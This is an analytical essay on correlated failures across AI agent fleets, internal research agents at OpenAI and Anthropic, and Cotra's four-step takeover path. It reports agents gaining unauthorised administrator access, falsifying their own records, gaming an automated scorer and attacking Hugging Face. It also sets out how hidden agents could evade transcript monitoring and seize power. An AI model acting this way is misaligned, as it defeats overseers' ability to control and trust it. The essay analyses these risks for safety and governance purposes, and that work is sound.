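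Researchers call this dependence algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021, showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker yet leave society worse off. Raghavan has since warned against relying on the comparison with farming. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that the same people lose out everywhere in areas such as hiring and lending. However, they examine objections about fairness, individual agency and the use of information, not about sudden breakdowns.

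### The same average, a different worst case

Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The failures could be independent, or they could all come from one cause that occurs in 1% of years.

| | Independent failures | One common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of five or more failures | 0.3% | 1% |
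| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

The fleet with the common cause looks safer in most years. When failures are independent, at least one agent fails in about two years out of three, so people keep learning how the agents fail. The fleet with the common cause has a 90% chance of going ten years without a failure, so a clean record is weak evidence that it is safe.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

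Companies often add a second agent as a backup or a check. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* warns that agents on one base model can fail on the same inputs, so the second agent can fail just when it is needed. A different model should help only if it makes different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard and 42% on the larger one. Picking wrong answers at random would have produced matches 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one model marked another's answers,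 it tended to score weaker models too highly because it marked the mistakes they shared as correct. This is a problem for teams that use a second model to score their agent's output.

Two models may share wrong answers more often than random choice would predict simply because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by checking how often other models gave the same wrong answer. They compared 38 models (703 pairs) on ten sets of test questions. On their scale, where 0 means no more shared failure than expected and 1 means the most possible, the average was about 0.14. They also used a text-compression program to estimate how much two models' ordinary writing had in common. The most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the least similar 0.086, so choosing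 dissimilar models might halve the excess shared failure but wouldn't remove it. Tieman and Markou didn't test whether systems built from dissimilar models are more reliable.

Comparing models in pairs can also hide how often all of them fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and knowing whether one is wrong doesn't help predict whether another is. All three are wrong together 12.5% of the time if their errors are fully independent, 25% of the time if the number of wrong models is always odd, and never if it is always even, but the pairwise figures are the same in each case.

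Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed on 17 of them. That is 5.2%, about twice the 2.3% expected from the pairwise correlations between models. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Errors in the answer key could also inflate the rate, because they would count as failures by every model.

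Other tests show how much a company could gain by adding models:

- In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), ten models attempted 157 planning tasks in simulated environments. The best model failed on 31. At least one of the others completed 16 of these, but 15 defeated all ten.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.
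- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern. At that level, averaging three models reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier work on other questions.

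Writing different software around the same model seems to help less. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), moving a model between three agent frameworks changed its score by at most two to three points. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the same broad types of failure dominated across 6,028 agent runs, regardless of which of three frontier models the agents used or what software surrounded it. This evidence is weaker than the direct comparisons, because agents can have similar scores and types of failure but fail on different tasks.

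### When similar behaviour helps

Agents that behave alike can also be right together. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and true value didn't explain. If *N* models have the same variance σ² in this part, and an average correlation of ρ, then

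variance of their average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. In the experiment, the variance was 0.021 with one model and could not fall below 0.010 however many models were used. More capable models were more alike, but seven models are too few to establish a general trend.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market. When the AI traders had accurate information, adding more of them kept the price closer to the true value. The researchers also tested the effect of giving every trader the same false commentary, which claimed that the estimate of fair value was 25–30% too high. In a market with only AI traders, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. The traders' similarity therefore made prices more or less accurate depending on whether their shared information was true.

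### How a failure spreads through a fleet

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) apply ideas from bank supervision to fleets of agents. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and presents only their own views. They argue that a shared model exposes a whole fleet to the same shock, much as a property crash hits many banks at once.

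They prove that a larger fleet doesn't dilute such a shock. If failures are independent, an average of 3.4 of the example's 100 agents fail in the worst 5% of years, and that proportion falls towards 1% as the fleet grows. With the common cause, an average of 20% of the fleet fails in those years (1% ÷ 5%), whether it has 100 agents or a million.

Failures can also spread from agent to agent, for example when a compromised agent passes on a malicious file. What matters is the average number of new cases that each case causes:

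new cases per case = number of contacts × chance of affecting each one.

If a compromised agent can reach 10 others and has a 5% chance of compromising each, it compromises 0.5 others on average. Those compromise another 0.25, and so on, for an average total of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 agents, including the first. With 30 contacts, the average rises to 1.5, and the failure can grow from one round to the next, though it may still die out early by chance. In a large fleet, the share *S* of agents that a major outbreak reaches is the positive solution of S = 1 − exp(−1.5 × S), or about 58%.

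| Contacts per agent | New cases per case | Result in a large fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | About 2 agents on average |
| 19 | 0.95 | About 20 agents on average |
| 30 | 1.5 | A major outbreak reaches 58% of the fleet |
| 40 | 2 | A major outbreak reaches 80% of the fleet |

Narrow deployment therefore lowers the risk where it reduces an agent's contacts, but new connections can undo the benefit. Going from 10 contacts to 19 adds only 18 agents to the average outbreak, but a few more contacts put most of the fleet at risk. A company that adds connections one at a time could cross the threshold of 1 without noticing.

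A compromised agent might also send messages that persuade other agents to act. Nagaraj and Lee show that the effects of shared software and persuasion can add up. If each case causes an average of 0.8 new cases through shared software and 0.4 through persuasion, neither route could sustain an outbreak alone. Together they cause 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1, and a major outbreak reaches 31% of the fleet. This assumes that a persuaded agent spreads the failure by both routes. If it can only pass on the message, this fleet stays below the threshold.

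Dividing the fleet into isolated segments limits an outbreak that starts in one place. With four equal segments, an outbreak that would have reached 80% of the fleet reaches 20%. But a bad model update starts in every segment at once, without needing any connections to spread.

### Splitting a fleet into separate domains

Nagaraj and Lee also consider fleets in which no two agents share a model. They assume that agents respond to one another, and more strongly under stress, as traders might copy each other in a falling market. The agents' losses then rise and fall together despite their different software. The excess risk is the gap between the average loss in the worst 5% of cases and the overall average.

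Nagaraj and Lee divide the fleet into *m* domains, with agents responding only to others in their own domain. In their simulation, the excess was 0.121 with one domain, 0.023 with 16 and 0.011 with 64. They say it falls as 1/√m, so halving the excess takes about four times as many domains. They consider this separation a real but weak control.

| Result | Status | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
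| A common shock doesn't shrink as the fleet grows | Theorem | Each agent's harm is a shared shock plus independent errors |
| Outbreaks can become fleet-wide above one new case per case | Theorem, for very large fleets | Random connections; each contact has the same independent chance |
| Isolated segments cap an outbreak | Theorem, for very large fleets | The outbreak starts in one place |
| Excess risk never rises with more domains, and eventually vanishes | Theorem | No shared model; each domain faces its own independent stress |
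| Excess risk falls at the rate of 1/√m | Observation from a simulation | The same, with illustrative numbers |

The assumption that domains come under stress independently is hard to meet, because a market crash would affect them all. Nagaraj and Lee call it a conjecture that AI agents respond to one another more under stress, and nobody has tested it. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models ignored their own information to follow others in 0–9% of decisions, compared with roughly 20% for finance professionals.

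None of the paper's numbers comes from a real fleet. Fleet-wide failures are so rare that a supervisor may have seen one or none, so their probability is very hard to estimate. The paper is therefore useful for showing which kinds of separation help against which failures, but not how likely those failures are.

Nagaraj and Lee also conclude that review after the fact can't reduce irreversible harm, and that only prevention or less shared exposure can. This follows almost directly from their assumption that review happens after the action. Requiring an employee to confirm a new bank account before any payment goes out counts as prevention in their terms.

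### Shared mistakes and shared aims

Most correlated failures would be outages or waves of identical errors. If 100 approval agents all misread an exclusion, patients could suffer, but the insurers could switch the agents off and give the cases back to nurses, and the agents wouldn't try to stop them. The measurements above show that models choose the same wrong answers and make similar trades, which isn't evidence that they share an aim.

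For a correlated failure to become a takeover, many agents would need the same misaligned aim, one that conflicts with what people want from them. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how this could happen. AI systems that seek influence behave well at first because good behaviour earns them more responsibility. Eventually people depend on automation so much that they couldn't recover if many systems failed together, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack. Influence-seeking systems then have a reason to stop cooperating. People can rebuild after an ordinary accident, but here they would face powerful systems they probably couldn't remove.

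Copies of one model might not need to communicate to act together. They could all see the same news and conclude that it was time to act. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through messages that investigators could read, but agents that acted together only because they had the same aim would leave no such record beforehand.

A shared model also changes the odds of misalignment. Suppose, for illustration, that any newly trained model has a 1% chance of having such an aim. If 100 agents run on 100 different models, and the chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one is misaligned, but the others would probably not help it and might report it. If all 100 run on one model, there is only a 1% chance that any agent is misaligned, but if one is, all of them are, including those that check the others' work.

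Whether it is safer to run agents on one model or many depends on what a single agent can do alone. Using many models creates more chances for disaster if a single agent has enough access to take control. If every agent is too confined for that, a shared model is the greater danger, because all the agents could turn against their operators at once. Narrow deployment therefore protects best when the agents run on different models, but most companies deploy narrow agents without varying the model.

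Buying from several developers might not provide that variety either. Dung and Mai argue that alignment techniques, like the layers of defence described earlier, protect best when they fail for different reasons. If competing developers train their models in similar ways, the same training flaw could give those models similar aims.

Shared mistakes can still contribute to a takeover. If the agents that use a company's cloud accounts and the agent that monitors them have the same blind spot, a misaligned system or a human attacker could exploit it. A wave of ordinary failures could also create the emergency that Christiano describes. But recovering from an outage can persuade people to keep manual backups, though Christiano worries that people may get so good at fixing small failures that they never see a medium-sized one as a warning.

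Companies can limit accidents from a bad update by giving it to a few agents first. This helps less if the model has a hidden aim, because a model waiting for an opportunity would behave well during the trial. Limits enforced by ordinary software, such as the database server's hold on unconfirmed bank details, are more dependable against a hidden aim because they don't fail for the same reasons as the model.

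## Research agents inside AI companies

AI companies use agents to help build their next models, and no insurer's step limit or approval rule applies to that work. These agents write training code, launch experiments and monitor computing clusters. Their tasks can be narrow, but they work inside systems that hold much of what a takeover would require, such as computing power, model weights and the software that oversees other agents.

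AI companies also use agents more heavily than their customers do. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that almost everyone at OpenAI used Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work, while use elsewhere was lower and more uneven. In June 2026, the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much output with Codex and ChatGPT as in November 2025.

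Researchers can rerun failed experiments, so they can use agents that an insurer wouldn't yet trust with claims.

### OpenAI's figures for its own agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) estimates how often agents finish staff-assigned research tasks without anyone stepping in.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
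| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), coding agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

The hours in the table are estimates too. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), explains how the company produced earlier figures of this kind. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 40 out of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 40 failed and 20 were uncertain, the reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

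The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the kinds of task also changed between March and October. For example, if researchers delegated only the two kinds of work above, and monitoring grew from 20% to 40% of the total, the average success rate would rise from 36% to 47% even if the agents hadn't improved. The company would still benefit from choosing suitable tasks.

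In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, so a researcher who spent a whole workday checking that output would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work. The median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at the prices customers pay, up from about $600 in mid-August. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000.

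People still choose what to work on. In the September report, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In November, OpenAI researchers still complained about the agents' research judgement. They examined ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited those to people, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, the model's successor.

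### Evidence from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of that work fully autonomously.

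IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages. Claude investigated how staff and agents carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated how automated the work was. The result therefore depends partly on Claude's judgement of its own contribution.

Anthropic also published figures on oversight. In August its agents made more than a billion decisions, and a monitoring system blocked more than 20,000 of them, about one in 47,000, before they took effect. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. The roughly 50 with the highest priority go to a person.

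So a person sees about one flagged transcript in 2,000. If a hidden group of agents produced ten flagged transcripts a week and the system escalated transcripts at random, a person would have a 12% chance of seeing any of them within six months. In fact, the system is meant to put the worst cases first, but agents that wanted to stay hidden would try to make their transcripts look unimportant. The protection therefore depends on how well the automated ranking resists deception.

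### Whether agents are speeding up AI development

Hours of agent work and completed tasks measure activity. METR tried to measure the effect on Anthropic's models. It estimated that they were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if it includes models from other companies. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

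METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The public therefore can't check much of the assessment's reasoning. The assessment also wasn't a controlled experiment, and progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to research with vaguer goals.

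Some readers on the forum LessWrong drew different conclusions from the same data. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) suggested that the results fit a jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by a milder acceleration. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) argued that OpenAI's November figures should reduce confidence in METR's conclusion. If agents were nearly doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, they should have a similar effect at OpenAI, but the number of experiments per researcher there had almost levelled off while agent use rose sharply. That comparison is suggestive, but a shortage of computing power could hold down the number of experiments even if each one became more useful.

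Staff opinion is weaker evidence. METR (2026) criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly because it was small and because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. The same caution applies to OpenAI's survey of 101 people, in which the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to frontier agents.

Faster progress doesn't by itself show that current models are dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #193* that by November, Anthropic had warned in its stock market filing that it might "imminently" meet its own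 definition of dramatically accelerated progress.

### Cotra's path from one company to governments

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack on Hugging Face, argued afterwards that a takeover could begin inside an AI company. The path has four links:

1. **Hidden deployment.** Agents keep running on the company's computers without staff knowing, and compromise the systems meant to detect them.
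2. **Influence over later models.** The company trains stronger models. The hidden agents draw these into the group and try to align them with the group's interests.
3. **Growing delegation.** The company hands over more of its research and operations, until the group controls how it develops new models.
4. **Dependence by governments.** Governments and armed forces come to rely fully on these systems, which makes it possible for the group to seize military and political power.

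In late August, Cotra expected frontier agents to be capable of the hidden deployment by around the end of February 2027. This isn't a forecast of a takeover by then, since the later steps could take much longer.

| Link | Evidence | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden deployment | In July, agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's research systems, and some falsified parts of their own records | Agents try to stay hidden for months and succeed |
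| Influence over later models | Agents on a different model reused material that the July group had left behind, and agents already write research code | Agents deliberately pass their aims on to a new model |
| Growing delegation | Unaided success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, and Claude's share of led work at Anthropic rose to 26% | The company also hands over decisions about its direction |
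| Dependence by governments | Some businesses already let agents act without review | Governments and armed forces can't function without the compromised systems |

The evidence is strongest for delegation, because two companies have measured it and it is rising at both. The evidence is also strong for the access a hidden deployment would need, but not for the motive. The July agents sought information about how a program would score them, and they did little to hide from people.

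Some readers of Cotra's argument doubted that "rogue" was the right word for agents that were trying too hard to complete a task. This matters because an agent that is only trying to pass a test has little reason to stay hidden once the test is over. Cotra replies that the agents were focused on fooling an automated scorer, and could easily have been much stealthier if they had focused on human investigators. Their projects had also outlasted individual agents. Neither point shows that the agents would have formed a goal lasting months, but a hidden deployment might not require one if new agents kept arriving with similar tasks.

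Others asked why OpenAI hadn't run the tests on machines with no connection to anything else. Isolation is a good solution for tests, but it works less well for research agents, which can't launch experiments without access to a cluster.

OpenAI's response to the incident is evidence that people can still intervene. On 20 July it temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards for their actions, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. A company that depended on agents to keep its own systems running would find such a shutdown harder. It would also have to trust reports on the repairs from agents that might have helped cause the problem.

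### Where enterprise limits could break the path

Narrow business agents have almost no effect on the first three links, which all lie inside the AI company. They could affect the last link, wide dependence, because it requires many organisations to give AI systems authority they can't easily take back.

Suppose, for illustration, that the four links have probabilities of 40%, 50%, 50% and 40%, each given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole path is

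0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 4%.

Halving the last probability would halve the total to 2%, even if nothing changed inside the AI company. A hospital or tax office could help lower that last probability by keeping staff who can do the work by hand, limiting what agents can change, and buying models from more than one developer.

Much would depend on who enforces the limits. A rule in the customer's own database doesn't depend on how the model behaves. But if the limit is a setting on a platform run by the compromised AI company, the hidden agents might be able to change it. Human approval is also less useful if staff rely on another agent from that AI company to tell them what to approve.

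A group of agents with strong hacking abilities might get around this protection by taking access that nobody had granted it. OpenAI reported in September that it had preliminary evidence of "critical cyber capabilities" in its Astra model, and restricted the model to more secure research environments. The group could also wait for dependence to grow. If slow adoption only postpones that dependence by five years, it only delays hidden agents that nobody finds in those years. The limits lower the risk if people use the time to find the hidden agents, or if some of the dependence never develops.

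Armed forces are the hardest case because business caution doesn't constrain them. A government that fears an enemy's AI may accept more dependence on AI than an insurer would.

### What business demand pays for

Enterprise agents can affect the start of the path to a takeover by bringing in revenue for AI companies. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used frontier models, and an insurer that uses one for routine claims pays a company that is probably also training stronger models. Narrow deployment could then reduce the danger from each business agent while helping to pay for training runs that carry their own dangers.

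Demand for agents grew quickly in 2026. Johnston and colleagues report that the number of active Codex users rose more than fivefold in the first half of the year, with the fastest growth among people outside its original audience of software developers. In November, Anthropic held what The Rundown AI called the biggest stock market launch ever. Both suggest that money is available for frontier development, but they don't show how much of it depends on narrow business agents. Programmers and individual subscribers pay for the same models, and investors may be betting on much more general systems than today's customers use.

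In the short run, customers and researchers compete for the same chips, so strong demand from businesses could make internal research more expensive. The median OpenAI researcher's agents use $2,400 worth of computing a day at list prices, or about $600,000 a year over 250 working days. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower. Over a longer period, AI companies can use the revenue from customers to buy more chips for both.

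The effect would be different if businesses moved to small specialised models. These are usually cheaper to run, can sometimes run on a company's own machines, and may lack many of the abilities that make a general model dangerous in the wrong role. The difficulty is the initial cost. A company that spends a fixed amount on training and testing a specialised model recovers it after

number of cases = fixed cost / saving per case.

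Suppose the fixed cost is $200,000, and the specialised model handles a case for $0.05 while a general one costs $0.50. The company needs about 444,000 cases to break even. An insurer with 5 million cases a year would reach that number in about a month, but one with 50,000 would take nearly nine years. If the price of the general model then fell to $0.10, the break-even point would rise to 4 million cases. Errors can also cancel the saving. If a mistake costs $100 to fix, one extra mistake in every 200 cases adds $0.50 per case.

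Specialised models therefore suit large volumes of similar work, while general models suit jobs that are varied or change often. The need for practical testing may also favour narrow products. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra discusses Narayanan's view that systems such as self-driving cars and travel-booking agents need to learn from real failures. This takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects, which is one reason developers build narrower systems. But a narrow product can still contain a general model, so building one doesn't necessarily move money away from frontier AI.

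Even a specialised model may depend on a general one, because distillation needs a stronger model as the teacher. A company might pay for the teacher once rather than for every case, which would reduce the frontier developer's revenue without ending it. So far, companies have tended to rent general models, so narrow demand is more likely to help fund frontier development than to draw investment away from it.

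### Amodei's proposed limits on AI companies

Rules for insurers and banks don't slow down research inside AI companies, so some proposals target those companies directly. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower capability gains to give safety work time to catch up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed this in November with an outline for US legislation. It has five parts:

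- AI companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with access similar to that of employees.
- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people.
- The government would help set the pace of frontier development, with the power to block risky training.

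The speed limits include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology will bring great benefits.

These measures address the early steps in Cotra's path. A waiting period would keep a new model away from the work where it could most easily influence its successor and give evaluators time to look for hidden aims. But time alone may not be enough. OpenAI staff had noticed agents using a message board about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the tests continued. An evaluator inside the company might have objected, but that could have helped only if someone was required to listen.

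How much a wait would lower the risk depends on how fast safety research reduces the hazard. If research can halve the hazard in 2.9 months, which is Gan's optimistic figure, a 90-day wait could at best cut it by about half. If halving it takes three years, 90 days would cut it by only about 5.5%.

The company might also spend the time on research with other models. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, the computing power used for training and experiments with that model class fell by 59.2% in a week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. Restricting only the strongest model could therefore leave a company's total research effort almost unchanged, although the work would at least rely on models whose behaviour people had studied for longer.

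Another problem, which Lorica raises, is what would count as AI-driven self-improvement. At Anthropic, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the measured work in August, but fully automated none of it. A rule against full automation would have stopped none of that work, and a rule against any significant help would have stopped nearly all of it. A speed limit on research assistance alone would not have covered the July agents, because OpenAI was testing them, not using them to build a model.

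Many critics question the motive. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic, and The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asks who would benefit most from the rules. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026). Rules with high fixed costs do tend to favour large firms. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 10% of a $200 million budget but only 0.1% of a $20 billion one. The waiting period, by contrast, would most hurt whichever company had the strongest new model, which could well be Anthropic.

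Others besides Amodei support some kind of pacing. Fist and Khan note that more than 1,300 employees of US frontier AI companies have signed a letter asking the government to support international work on tools for pacing. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good. Domestic rules would be quicker to introduce but would leave foreign developers free to continue. Amodei wants to combine them with export controls and coordination with China.

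Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators, and METR's assessment shows the uses and limits of such access. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the private version of the same document, called it plausible that the speedup had exceeded that factor. METR could read both versions and disclose the difference. But Anthropic decided which underlying evidence to redact, and a law based on Amodei's outline would have to settle whether companies keep that power.
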